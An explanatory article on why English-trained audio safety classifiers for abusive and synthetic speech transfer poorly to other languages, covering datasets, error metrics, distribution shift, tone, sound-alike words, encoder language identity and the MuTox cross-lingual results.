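# Why English-trained audio safety classifiers fail in other languages, and how to extend them

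## What audio safety classifiers do and where English enters their training

An audio safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores speech for particular harms. Two kinds dominate the research. Detectors of abusive speech flag insults, slurs, threats, sexual remarks and other speech that a platform's rules forbid, which papers also call toxic or policy-violating. Detectors of synthetic speech distinguish voices that a machine made or altered (deepfake or spoofed speech, in many papers) from genuine human recordings, which the field calls bona fide speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a narrower use in a voice assistant, where a classifier checks the assistant's own speech and blocks it when the voice is not the chosen preset. Researchers and companies built most of the early classifiers on English. Their accuracy in other languages ranges from nearly as high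 as in English to close to chance.

The two main tasks are detecting abuse, which lies mostly but not entirely in the words, and detecting synthetic speech, where the words hardly matter because a cloned voice can say something as harmless as a weather forecast. For *MuTox*, a dataset of speech in 30 languages, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to mark profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and bullying. Annotators also noted whether the offence came from particular words or from the effect on the listener, as with an aggressive tone or a veiled threat. Saying that it would be a pity if something happened to your family, for example, is a threat that contains no offensive words. For synthetic speech, Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, distinguish traces that synthesis software leaves in the signal from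 oddities of pronunciation, timing and pitch. Detectors of synthetic speech often work better in some languages than in others, even though the signal traces can be found without a transcript.

Both problems are multilingual in practice. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports millions of minutes of speech a day in 30 languages on the gaming platform, although the company started with English alone. Fraud is not limited to English either. Sun and colleagues describe XTTS, a cloning system that can reproduce a voice in 16 languages from very little reference audio, although the best-known cases involve English speakers: a cloned chief executive's voice that cost a British energy company $243,000 in 2019, and robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice during the 2024 US primaries. Listeners are a poor safeguard. In one online experiment in Sun and colleagues'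 survey, they spotted about 73% of fakes, with no difference between English and Mandarin.

The field's foundational datasets are in English. For abuse, the usual starting point is *DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021), which draws on eleven open speech collections. It has about two million utterances, of which only some 5,000 are abusive, and more than half of those come from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language* (2023) still described it as the only public dataset of its kind for English conversation. For synthetic speech, the standard benchmark is ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. Its earlier editions used VCTK, which contains recordings of around 100 speakers in an echo-free room. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) switched to Multilingual LibriSpeech, which is far more varied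 and has over 4,000 speakers, but used only the English part. Newer benchmarks cover more languages. The evaluation set in *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) has six language conditions from the Asia-Pacific region, and English, including Singapore English, makes up 42% of it.

### One clip, from waveform to action

Suppose a player in a voice chat speaks for ten seconds. At 16,000 samples a second, the input rate for Roblox's current model, the clip is a list of 160,000 numbers. A deployed system first selects which audio to process. *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* describes a voice activity detector that passes on only human speech, and a 15-second window, chosen because three quarters of the utterances in Roblox's voice chat were shorter. The ten-second clip fits in that window, but it would have to be cut for the baseline detectors in ASVspoof 5, which take four seconds of audio.

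The system then converts the samples into features. The older method, which Ghosh and colleagues used as one baseline, slides a 25-millisecond window along the clip in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands at each step. Ten seconds of speech gives a table of roughly 1,000 rows and 80 columns. The newer method passes the waveform through a speech encoder, a large neural network already trained on many hours of audio to turn sound into vectors. One widely used encoder, wav2vec 2.0, learns without labels. The training procedure masks stretches of audio, and the network has to pick the right content for each gap from among decoys. Each resulting vector reflects the surrounding speech as well as the moment it represents.

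Pooling reduces the sequence to a single vector, most simply by averaging over time. A classification head, which can be as small as one layer of weights, turns that vector into a score between 0 and 1. A synthetic speech detector needs only one score. An abuse classifier usually needs several, because a sentence can be both profane and discriminatory. Roblox's current model produces eight. During training, developers either freeze the encoder and adjust only the later parts, or fine-tune the encoder as well.

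The operator picks a threshold for the classifier's score, and a clip that scores above it triggers an action. Roblox uses a second model to select the consequence, starting with a warning and moving to harsher measures if the behaviour continues. For a voice assistant, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists steering or interrupting the reply, playing a spoken safety message and, in higher-risk cases, ending the conversation.

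### Measuring the errors

Take 1,000 clips, 100 of them abusive and 900 harmless, and let one classifier score them all. Three possible thresholds might give these invented counts:

| Threshold | Abusive clips flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| Middle | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Low | 90 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

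Recall is the share of abusive clips that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged clips that are abusive. The first row gives a recall of 60% at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, a common way to report results for a system that must rarely flag harmless clips. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is 0.71 in the middle row. Some papers also compute F1 for the harmless class and average the two scores, which they call macro-averaged F1.

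Two other measures do not depend on a threshold chosen in advance. At the low threshold, the classifier misses 10 of 100 abusive clips and wrongly flags 90 of 900 harmless ones. Both error rates are 10%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 10%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of pairs of one abusive and one harmless clip in which the abusive clip scores higher. These clips form 90,000 such pairs, so if the abusive clip scores higher in 85,500 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and an EER of 50%.

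Precision, unlike the other measures in the table, changes with how rare abuse is. If the same 100 abusive clips were among 10,000 clips, the classifier at the middle threshold would flag 80 of them along with 495 harmless clips. Precision would drop from 64% to 14%, although the classifier would be no worse. Roblox ran into this problem when it moved from reported clips, where violations are common, to all voice chat, where they are uncommon, and it began its live trials with conservative thresholds.

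The terms "miss" and "false alarm" are easy to misread in the literature on synthetic speech. Wang and colleagues treat bona fide speech as the class to accept, so their "miss" is a genuine recording that the detector rejects and their "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts. Swapping the two terms doesn't change the EER.

### Transcribing first

The main alternative for detecting abusive speech is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the clip and a text classifier scores the transcript. Text classifiers can learn from far larger labelled collections than audio classifiers, but the transcript omits tone and passes every transcription error to the text classifier. A transcript alone doesn't help detect synthetic speech, because a perfect fake and the real speaker produce the same words.

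Ghosh and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 20,000 English clips, a quarter of them abusive. The text classifier reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.934 with human transcripts, but at best 0.744 with automatic ones, whose average word error rate ranged from 27% to 43% depending on the recogniser. The best classifier working directly on audio scored 0.877, which required fine-tuning its encoder. An otherwise similar audio classifier with a frozen encoder scored 0.457, while labelling every clip harmless would have scored about 0.43.

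Better speech recognition can reverse this ranking. In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà and colleagues used the newer recogniser Whisper and found an AUC in English of 0.75 for the cascade and 0.63 for direct audio. Their comparison favours text, because they selected the clips for annotation by running a text classifier on transcripts, and for the audio classifier they trained only a small head on an existing encoder. Together, the two studies do not settle which approach is more accurate, even in English.

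Cost often determines whether a platform transcribes speech before classifying it. Roblox judged it too slow and expensive to transcribe all of its voice chat, so it used a speech recogniser and a text classifier offline to label training audio, then trained a compact audio model on those labels. Such a model doesn't need transcripts in use, but it can still inherit the recogniser's weaknesses, including poor performance in a particular language.

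### Three places where English enters

English can dominate the audio the encoder learned from, the labelled clips from which the classifier learned what counts as harmful, or the clips the operator used to set the threshold. "English-only" may describe one, two or all three of these, and papers do not always make clear which.

Hurt and O'Donnell (2026), in *Is Broader Better?*, varied the encoder and kept the rest fixed. They trained detectors of synthetic speech on the English labels of ASVspoof 2019, using four frozen encoders of the same size and design. On test clips from the same source all four had an EER below 4%. On In-the-Wild, an English test set much further from the training data, the results spread out:

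| Languages in the encoder's pretraining | EER on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|
| 1 (English) | 46.8% |
| 53 | 39.0% |
| 128 | 18.3% |
| 1,406 | 22.7% |

An English-only encoder thus left the detector close to guessing, even on English. This result is hard to attribute to language alone, because the encoders trained on more languages were also trained on more audio, up to about 500,000 hours compared with some 50,000, and the two effects cannot be separated using public models. The training method also mattered. HuBERT, another English-only encoder, learned from the same recordings through a different training task and brought the error down to 26.5%. The experiment does show that two detectors with identical English labels can perform very differently because of what their encoders were trained on beforehand.

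The language of the labelled training data affects accuracy even when the encoder is multilingual. In *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on the English clips of ASVspoof 5. Across four designs for the later layers, the EER was 5% to 6% on the ASVspoof 5 test set, which is also in English, 14% to 19% on a Spanish set and 22% to 30% on a Chinese one. They then added training data in 23 languages, including about eight hours of Spanish fakes but no Chinese. With their best design, the Spanish EER fell from 17.9% to 3.0%, while the Chinese EER stayed above 23%.

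This is fairly good evidence that labels in the target language help. But the added data also improved results on two English test sets from outside ASVspoof, so some of the Spanish gain probably came from a wider range of fakes rather than from Spanish itself. The Chinese set was also noisy, which may have kept its error high regardless of language.

Abusive-speech classifiers combine encoder and label languages in other ways. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, paired an English-only encoder with English labels in one set of experiments, and a multilingual encoder with labels in five languages in another. In preliminary experiments, they found that the encoder must already have been trained on the languages of the labelled clips. *MuTox* includes a classifier with a multilingual encoder and speech labels in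 English and Spanish only, and tests it zero-shot, that is, in languages for which it had seen no labelled examples. Calling all of these classifiers "English-trained" would leave out which languages the encoder and the labels cover, which is most of what a reader needs to predict how well they will work in, say, Turkish.

Thresholds are the easiest of the three to overlook, because a badly placed threshold doesn't change AUC or EER. If all 1,000 clips, abusive and harmless, scored somewhat higher in a second language but kept the same ranking, the AUC would still be 0.95 and the EER still 10%. But the high threshold, tuned to flag 9 of the 900 harmless clips in English, might now flag 90, as many as the low threshold flags in English. Wang and colleagues report two versions of their main cost measure for a related reason. One uses the best threshold for the test set, chosen using its labels,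 and the other uses a threshold fixed beforehand, as a system in use would. When Roblox evaluated its current model, it set a separate threshold for each language so that 1% of harmless speech would be flagged in each.

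## How differences between languages affect the classifier

A separate threshold for each language works when a change of language moves all scores up or down together. Some differences between languages do more damage, because they also change which clips score above which. Statisticians tell these cases apart by splitting up the joint probability of inputs and labels. Let x be the sound of a clip and y its label, harmful or harmless. Then, in any language,

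P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Let P₁ be the distribution of sounds x and labels y in English, and P₂ the distribution in the new language. In covariate shift, the sounds differ but any given sound should still get the same label, so P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x) while P₁(y|x) = P₂(y|x). Unfamiliar consonants and different microphones can both cause it. In concept shift, the same sound should get one label in English and another in the new language, so P₁(y|x) ≠ P₂(y|x). In label shift, harm is more or less common in the new language, so P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y), but harmful clips sound the same in both languages, as do harmless ones.

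Label shift is the easiest to handle because it changes precision but not recall or the false positive rate, as in the earlier example where abuse became rarer. A classifier can therefore look much worse in one language just because its speakers are more polite on that platform.

Whether a difference between languages counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on how much speech x covers. Two syllables cut out of a recording may be a harmless filler in Mandarin and a slur in English, which is concept shift. Ten seconds of the same recording clearly show that the speaker is using Mandarin, and a classifier trained on Mandarin speech could use that context, which a classifier trained only on English has never had to do.

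### Sounds, tone and rhythm

Each language uses a limited set of speech sounds (phones) and has its own rules about which may follow which. Japanese allows few consonant clusters, for example, so "strike" becomes "sutoraiku". The resulting errors are easiest to see in a cascade, where a text classifier reads a speech recogniser's transcript. A recogniser with an English vocabulary can't write down a foreign word, so it substitutes the nearest English ones, which may be obscene. 99% Invisible's *Craptions* recounts how YouTube's automatic captions turned Ncuti Gatwa's Rwandan first name, pronounced roughly "shoo-tee", into a swear word when the BBC introduced him as the new lead of *Doctor Who*. A text classifier reading that transcript would have flagged his name as profanity.

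A classifier that works directly on audio doesn't have to match sounds to a fixed list of words, and its encoder may be less tied to one language than expected. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) tested four wav2vec 2.0 encoders, each pretrained on a single language (English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese), on those languages and Thai. At every layer they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the phone in a stretch of speech. Probes did better when the encoder's language matched the test language, but only from the middle layers on, and the advantage was mostly small. An English encoder thus preserves most of the information that distinguishes the sounds of Vietnamese. These results don't show whether a classification head trained on English would use that information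 well.

Speech encoders capture tone less reliably than phones. In a tone language, pitch distinguishes words. Mandarin *cāo*, with a high level tone, means to drill or exercise, while *cào*, with a falling tone, is a common obscenity. Gubian and colleagues' probes were almost always less accurate on tones than on phones, although they had only four to six tones to choose from and around 40 or 50 phones. *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (2024) found that encoders trained on non-tonal languages still carry a good deal of information about Mandarin and Vietnamese tones. Fine-tuning these encoders for transcription reduced that information, which makes sense because pitch rarely helps to spell an English word. The same fine-tuning strengthened tone in encoders trained on tonal languages. An encoder tuned to transcribe English is therefore a poor starting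 point for a Mandarin abuse classifier, which may be unable to distinguish *cāo* from *cào*.

A head trained on English could also make the opposite mistake and classify the ordinary rises and falls in pitch of Cantonese as heated speech, because English speakers use pitch to express agitation, among other things.

Differences in stress, rhythm and speaking rate can also cause errors in a classifier trained on English. English speakers lengthen stressed syllables and shorten the rest, while Spanish speakers keep syllables more even and usually produce more of them per second. Pace is a cue to abuse. *Abusive Speech Detection in Indic Languages Using Acoustic Features* (Spiesberger et al., 2023) reports an average of 2.1 voiced segments a second in abusive clips from Indian chatrooms and 1.2 in harmless ones. If a classifier learned its cut-off for "fast" from English, normal conversation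 in a faster language would be closer to that cut-off than normal English conversation. A synthetic-speech detector that has learned to treat even timing as a sign of a machine might also reject genuine speakers of a language with even timing.

Voice quality also conveys different information in different languages. In English, a breathy or creaky voice mostly reflects mood, style or health. In Gujarati, breathiness can distinguish one vowel from another, and in northern Vietnamese, creak is part of certain tones. Few studies have directly tested how rhythm or voice quality misleads safety classifiers, so these differences are reasons to test a classifier in a given language, but they don't show that it will fail.

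Accents and dialects produce the same effects within a language. *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes*, by Choe, Chen and colleagues, examines the mistakes that the captioning service Otter made with English speakers from different language backgrounds. It looks at individual sounds, because an overall word error rate doesn't show which sounds go wrong or what a developer should fix. Evidence from moderation itself is much weaker. In *Improve Voice Chat Moderation for Verified Adults in 17+ Games*, a post on Roblox's developer forum, a user says players have reported five-minute bans for, among other things, speaking in a Scottish or Irish accent. The user also complains that Roblox doesn't tell players which phrase triggered a ban, so nobody outside the company can check whether the accent was the cause.

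Any system that assigns one language to each clip fails when speakers switch languages mid-sentence. If a mostly Hindi clip ends with an English insult and the operator routes it to a Hindi model, that model has to judge the English too. Pooling makes this worse, because when a classifier averages its vectors over ten seconds, a one-second insult contributes only a tenth of the result. In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) replaced averaging with probes that could weight some moments more than others. Mean accuracy at matching speech to its meaning rose from 36% to 52% with one encoder and from 26% to 44% with another.

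Mixed languages are hard to process even in writing. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system that rewrites toxic sentences politely in 15 languages. The system repeatedly missed toxicity in sentences that contained several toxic elements. This error was most common in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English, where it affected 6.7% of the rewritten sentences. A voice classifier has to process the same mixture without spaces between the words.

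### Words that sound alike

Mandarin speakers fill pauses with 那个, literally "that", much as English speakers say "um". They commonly pronounce it *nèi ge* or *nà ge*, which the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy over USC professor's use of Chinese word* (2020) spells out as NAY-guh and NAH-guh. In Korean, *niga* is a colloquial word for "you" and *naega* means "I". All of these can sound like the n-word to English speakers.

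*Nèi ge* only partly resembles the slur. Its first vowel glides from "eh" towards "ee", while the slur has the short vowel of "big". The Mandarin *g* is closer to an English *k* without the puff of air, and the first syllable has a falling tone. An encoder can represent all these differences, but English training data does little to teach a classifier head to use them, because hardly any other English word sounds close enough to the slur for them to matter.

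A single common word could cause many false positives. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a classifier flags 1% of harmless clips in English. Suppose also that *nèi ge* occurs in 20% of harmless Mandarin clips, which is plausible for a filler that people repeat several times in a row, and that the classifier mistakes it for the slur in one out of ten of those clips. The filler alone would add two percentage points, roughly tripling the false positive rate to 3%. Raising the threshold would remove these errors, but the classifier would then miss quieter or less clear uses of real slurs.

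The best-known dispute over the word involved human listeners. In August 2020 Gregory Patton, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, used the filler as an example in an online business class. Black students complained to the dean, and another professor replaced Patton for the rest of the term. The university's investigation found that he had meant no offence and broken no rule, according to VOA Learning English's *The Sound of a Foreign Word Caused Debate on US Campus*. There is no well-documented case of an automatic moderation system mistaking the Mandarin or Korean words for the English slur.

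Automatic captions have made very similar errors. In *Live Captions Slur Problem* (2022), a post on Zoom's user forum, a member of a synagogue reported that live captions turned the Hebrew word *nigun*, a melody, into a slur, and that the only remedy the congregation had found was to turn captions off whenever someone spoke Hebrew. NewsNation cites a Wired report of a phone transcript that turned the Persian name Negar into a slur. Similar errors occur when English speech is subtitled in another language. The Star's *South Korean TV under fire over profanity glitch in AI subtitles* (2026) describes how the South Korean broadcaster KBS, during the launch of NASA's Artemis II in April 2026, showed automatic subtitles that mistook the word "pitch" for an English expletive and displayed its Korean equivalent. KBS blamed the similar pronunciation, Star News Korea (2026) reported. A moderation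 system reading any of these transcripts would have found an apparently clear violation.

Exempting the sound-alike word whenever someone speaks Korean would create the kind of gap that people exploit. In 2018 the streaming service Twitch suspended Nick De Cesare, an American living in Korea, after viewers flooded his text chat with *naega*, according to AltChar's *Twitch bans a League of Legends streamer due to Korean pronouns* (2018). They chose the pronoun because it sounds like the slur and slips past filters. It is unclear from the article whether a person or a program imposed the ban. Either way, the pronoun was offensive because of the viewers' intention, which can't be determined from the word's sound or dictionary meaning.

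### Cues that cross languages

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how well a classifier can detect abuse without using words. They used ADIMA, a collection of 11,775 recordings in ten languages from chatrooms on the Indian platform ShareChat, 43% of them abusive. From each recording they extracted 88 measurements of loudness, pitch, timing, voice quality and the distribution of energy across frequencies. They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on these measurements alone, without a pretrained encoder. The paper that introduced ADIMA had already reported good transfer between languages, but with encoders that had learned from speech in the target languages.

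The measure was unweighted average recall (UAR), the average of the recall for abusive clips and the recall for harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored from 0.66 to 0.84. Classifiers trained on nine languages and tested on the tenth scored from 0.70 in Bhojpuri to 0.84 in Odia. They averaged 0.77 across all ten languages, compared with 0.78 for classifiers trained on the test language itself. Having no labels in the target language made almost no difference to the average score, even though the ten languages belong to two unrelated families.

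Loudness accounted for most of the classifiers' performance. Average loudness alone separated abusive from harmless recordings with an AUC of 0.82. Pitch made no consistent difference, which may explain why the classifiers trained on the other nine languages still worked well on Punjabi, which has lexical tone, scoring 0.80.

The signal that carried over between languages was probably anger, or just excitement. According to the study, the 88 measurements tend to confuse happiness with anger, so a delighted player shouting after a win might be flagged as abusive, while sarcasm and quiet threats would go undetected. All the recordings also came from ShareChat, so their acoustic conditions were fairly similar. In a new setting, loudness would depend on microphones and volume settings as much as on temper. The study did not include English, so its finding that shouting is a shared signal across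 Indian languages on ShareChat only suggests that the same is true for an English-trained classifier.

Research on speech emotion recognition suggests that classifiers transfer less well from English. In *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, Mi, Ma and Toda (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish happy, angry, sad and neutral speech, then tested them on languages that had no labels in the training data. With four classes, random guessing would give an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 25%.

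| Training language → test language | Training language only | Other languages added | New training method | Labels in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 52.2% | 88.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| English → French | 45.8% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| English → Mandarin | 58.4% | 71.1% | 78.1% | 97.1% |
| Mandarin → German | 85.4% | 88.5% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Average of all nine pairs | 59.5% | 73.2% | 82.3% | 91.9% |

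The second column adds labelled speech in three other languages, none of them the test language. The new method uses the same data, but trains the encoder to place clips with the same emotion close together, especially when their languages differ, and to leave out information that identifies the speaker.

In the fourth row, training on Mandarin alone gave 85% on German and training on English alone gave 52%, even though German is far closer to English than to Mandarin. The likely reason is that the recordings differed. The English clips came from the sitcom *Friends*, with more than 300 speakers and a laugh track, while the Mandarin and German collections each had ten speakers. The encoders also differed, since each had learned from the training language. Much of the apparent language gap is probably a difference between kinds of recording, and the same may be true of any safety classifier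 whose English data came from one source and whose Turkish data came from another. The German test set had only 38 clips and the French one 42, so differences of a few points mean little.

Some encoders also represent meaning in a way that carries over between languages. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier tested nine encoders on up to 76 languages. They trained linear probes to map each encoder's vectors to those of a text model, then measured how often the mapped vector of a spoken sentence matched the correct English text. On a set of 40 languages with 350 test sentences, the largest encoder, OmniASR-7B, had an average accuracy of 30% when the probe was trained on the test language and 33% when it was trained on all the others. The second kind of probe had far more training data, so the comparison is uneven, but it couldn't have scored higher unless the encoder represented some of the meaning in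 a common form across languages. For XEUS, an encoder that covers over 4,000 languages, accuracy was 33% with the first kind of probe but only 15% with the second, so good results within each language did not guarantee transfer.

Languages with little recorded speech benefited least from larger encoders. Increasing the encoder's size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy from 14% to 68% in the languages with the most recorded speech, but only from 6% to 12% in those with the least. In these low-resource languages, an abuse classifier with such an encoder would get little information about what people are saying and might rely on cues such as loudness instead.

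### Language identity inside the encoder

Encoders also represent which language someone is speaking, even when nobody trained them to. *XLS-R* (2021) fine-tuned an encoder pretrained only on English to identify languages. Its error rate on 33 of them was 7.2%, compared with 5.7% for a multilingual encoder of the same size. Fine-tuning could have added much of that ability, but *Accidental Learners* (2022) also got good results from frozen encoders when it used the right layers. It attributes this to those layers separating phones most clearly, since knowing which phones occur and how often is nearly enough to identify the language. In MMS, an encoder trained on over 1,000 languages, *SSHR* (2023) found that language information was strongest in layers 8 to 12 of 24.

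The best layer depends on the task and the encoder. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) trained small heads to recognise ten bilingual speakers in either English or Cantonese, then tested the heads in the other language. In three encoders, including wav2vec 2.0, the change of language had the largest effect in the final layers. The same people spoke both languages, so differences between voices can't explain the effect.

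A little algebra shows how this information can distort scores. Suppose that the head is linear, with s = w·x + b, where x is now the encoder's vector, w the learned weights and b a constant. Split x into m, the average vector for the language, and u, the clip's departure from that average. The score becomes

s = w·u + (w·m + b)

In English-only training, the average vector m is the same for every clip, so the part in brackets is constant and training does not constrain w·m. In a second language with average m₂ instead of m₁, every score shifts by w·(m₂ − m₁). If nothing else changes, only the threshold is wrong. Subtracting each language's average from its vectors (centring) removes the shift and needs no labels.

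Krahn and Fosler-Lussier saw a similar effect in models fine-tuned for transcription. Probes on one fine-tuned version of OmniASR-7B scored 82% when trained on the test language but 57% when trained on the other languages. Centring closed much of this gap, but it did little for the original OmniASR encoders, which had hardly any offset to remove.

The head can also learn language identity as a shortcut. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection*, with German, Czech and Spanish speakers. They trained a classifier on Parkinson's patients and healthy people in two of the languages but only healthy people in the third. A simple probe could identify the language from the encoders' vectors almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99 where chance was 0.33. Because all the training speakers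 of the third language were healthy, the classifier could treat that language as a sign of health, and it missed many of the patients who spoke it.

A safety team can easily create the same problem. Harmless speech in a new language is easier to collect than abusive speech, so the team might add thousands of harmless Turkish clips to an English dataset. The classifier then learns to treat Turkish as a sign that speech is harmless. False positives fall, which looks like progress, but recall falls too, and the team won't notice that without abusive Turkish clips to test on. Conversely, if most of the fake clips in a training set are in one language, a detector may mislabel real speech in that language as fake.

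Centring only partly solved the problem for Kim and colleagues. After they aligned the averages of the healthy speakers, a probe could still identify the patients' language with an F1 of 0.94, because languages also differ in how clips spread around their average. That kind of difference can reorder the clips, which no choice of threshold can fix. Their own method predicts each speaker's vector from a separate language-identification model and subtracts the prediction. This lowered the probe's F1 for patients to 0.62 and raised the F1 for detecting the disease from 0.52 to 0.87.

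That gain calls for caution because each test included all the patients in the target language but only a fifth of its healthy speakers. If the two groups were originally about equal in size, a classifier that called everyone a patient would have scored about 0.91. It is more encouraging that thresholds chosen on the training data caught roughly the intended share of patients in the new language, which they had failed to do before. But the method has not yet been shown to work for detecting abuse or synthetic speech.

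Language information in an encoder does not always hurt accuracy. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026) compared how well encoders recognised spontaneous speech in Indian languages. With wav2vec 2.0, accuracy tended to be lower in languages that a probe could identify more easily. Two other encoders were accurate whether or not the language was easy to identify. A team will almost certainly find language identity in its encoder, but it still has to check whether the classifier head depends on it.

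### What counts as an insult

Culture affects whether speech counts as abusive, but not whether a voice is synthetic. For abuse, the probability of a label given the audio, P(y|x), therefore changes between cultures even when the classifier recognizes every word correctly.

*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) extracted the most frequent toxic expressions from texts in several languages and found a few, such as "idiot" and the most common English obscenity, in nearly all of them. But the German texts also contained wordplay aimed at refugees, which makes sense only to someone who follows German politics. Modulate, a company that sells voice moderation, notes in *Making ToxMod Multilingual* that Korean insults sometimes draw on family relationships in ways English ones rarely do. Even if an English-trained classifier understood Korean perfectly, it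 might not flag a remark about somebody's mother.

Variation within a language causes the same problem. *GemDetox* gives the example of "vale pico", a vulgar phrase used in parts of South America to call something worthless, which a classifier trained on other varieties of Spanish could easily miss. The paper also found that annotators of the Hebrew test data had given explicit insults, partisan hate speech and plain political disapproval the same label. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to flag political criticism in Hebrew but not in English, and doing so would raise its test scores.

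Removing language identity from the encoder can't fix any of this, and may make it worse, because the classifier needs to know the language to apply the right standard. People from outside the culture have similar difficulties. In a user study for *LLM-C3MOD*, a system that helps people moderate hate speech in languages other than their own, participants from Indonesia and Germany struggled with cultural references, sentiment and internet slang in Korean posts.

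## Testing English-trained detectors of abusive speech in other languages

Researchers need two classifiers to measure how well a detector of abusive speech transfers to another language. They train the first on labelled clips in a source language, ideally English alone, then freeze its weights and test it on clips in a target language absent from its labelled training data. They train the second in the same way but add labelled clips in the target language, and test it on the same recordings. The difference between the two scores estimates how much accuracy the detector loses without target-language labels.

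A low score in a new language is hard to interpret without a second classifier trained with labels in that language, because the test clips may simply be difficult. In the *MuTox* experiments by Costa-jussà and colleagues, a classifier with no Italian or Estonian labels had an AUC of 0.60 on Italian speech and 0.77 on Estonian. Adding labels in those languages raised the figures to 0.66 and 0.85. The Italian clips were hard for both classifiers, and the missing labels did slightly more harm in Estonian, even though the zero-shot score was higher there.

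The comparison isolates the effect of labels, not of the encoder's pretraining, so a good zero-shot result doesn't show that the classifier will work in a language the encoder wasn't pretrained on. If the second classifier gets very few labels in the target language, the gap between the two classifiers will look small even where more labels would help a lot.

### The MuTox results

The MuTox classifier is a small head with about 600,000 weights on top of SONAR, a frozen encoder that places speech and text from many languages in one vector space. Its zero-shot version was trained on English and Spanish data. The English data consisted of about 13,600 newly labelled clips, 9,800 clips from DeToxy and 21,900 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw, a text dataset with toxicity labels. The Spanish data consisted of 13,700 clips. A second version was also trained on 1,200 to 1,500 clips in each of 28 other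 languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested both versions on two sets of held-out clips, one about twice as large as the other. They ran each test on the speech itself and again on Whisper transcripts. They measured AUC and recall at a fixed precision. For most languages, they set the threshold so that 30% of flagged clips were toxic, or a higher share if a simple word-list detector's precision exceeded 30%.

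| Measure | English and Spanish labels only | Labels in all 30 languages, published average | Labels in all 30 languages, averaged over the same 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, speech | 0.77 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.80 |
| AUC, transcripts | 0.77–0.78 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Recall, speech | 0.40–0.43 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.52 |
| Recall, transcripts | 0.42 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.57 |

The ranges cover the two test sets. The second classifier's published averages include English and Spanish, on which it did badly when given speech. For a fairer comparison, the last column averages the paper's per-language figures over the 28 languages on which both versions were tested.

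Without labels in the target language, the classifier's AUC was 0.02 or 0.03 lower. On speech in the larger test set, adding those labels didn't improve AUC in ten of the 28 languages. How closely a language is related to Spanish doesn't explain whether the labels helped. They didn't help in Portuguese or Catalan, but they also didn't help in Hungarian or Mandarin, and they raised AUC by 0.06 in Italian, another Romance language.

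The loss was much larger when measured by recall. Out of 100 toxic clips, the zero-shot classifier caught 40 to 43 from speech and 42 from transcripts. The classifier trained with labels in the target language caught 52 from speech and 57 from transcripts. Transcribing first therefore helped only when the classifier had labels in the target language, possibly because a transcript provides the words but the classifier still has to learn which ones are insulting.

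The zero-shot classifier's recall of 0.93 on Turkish speech in the larger test set is probably a misprint. Its recall on Turkish in the smaller set is 0.13. A classifier that caught 93% of the toxic Turkish clips in the larger set at a precision of 0.3 would have an AUC of at least about 0.77, but the paper's AUC for Turkish is 0.74. Without Turkish, the average recall in the larger set is 0.41 for the zero-shot classifier and 0.53 for the one with target-language labels, so the gap is slightly wider than the table suggests.

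### Losses among the highest-scoring clips

French is the clearest example of how two classifiers can have similar AUCs but different recall. The larger test set has 1,477 French clips, 124 of them toxic, and both classifiers had an AUC of 0.80 on the speech. But at the fixed precision, the zero-shot classifier caught 31% of the toxic clips (about 38) and the other caught 53% (about 66). On the smaller test set, the AUCs were also almost equal, but recall was 26% for the zero-shot classifier and 40% for the other.

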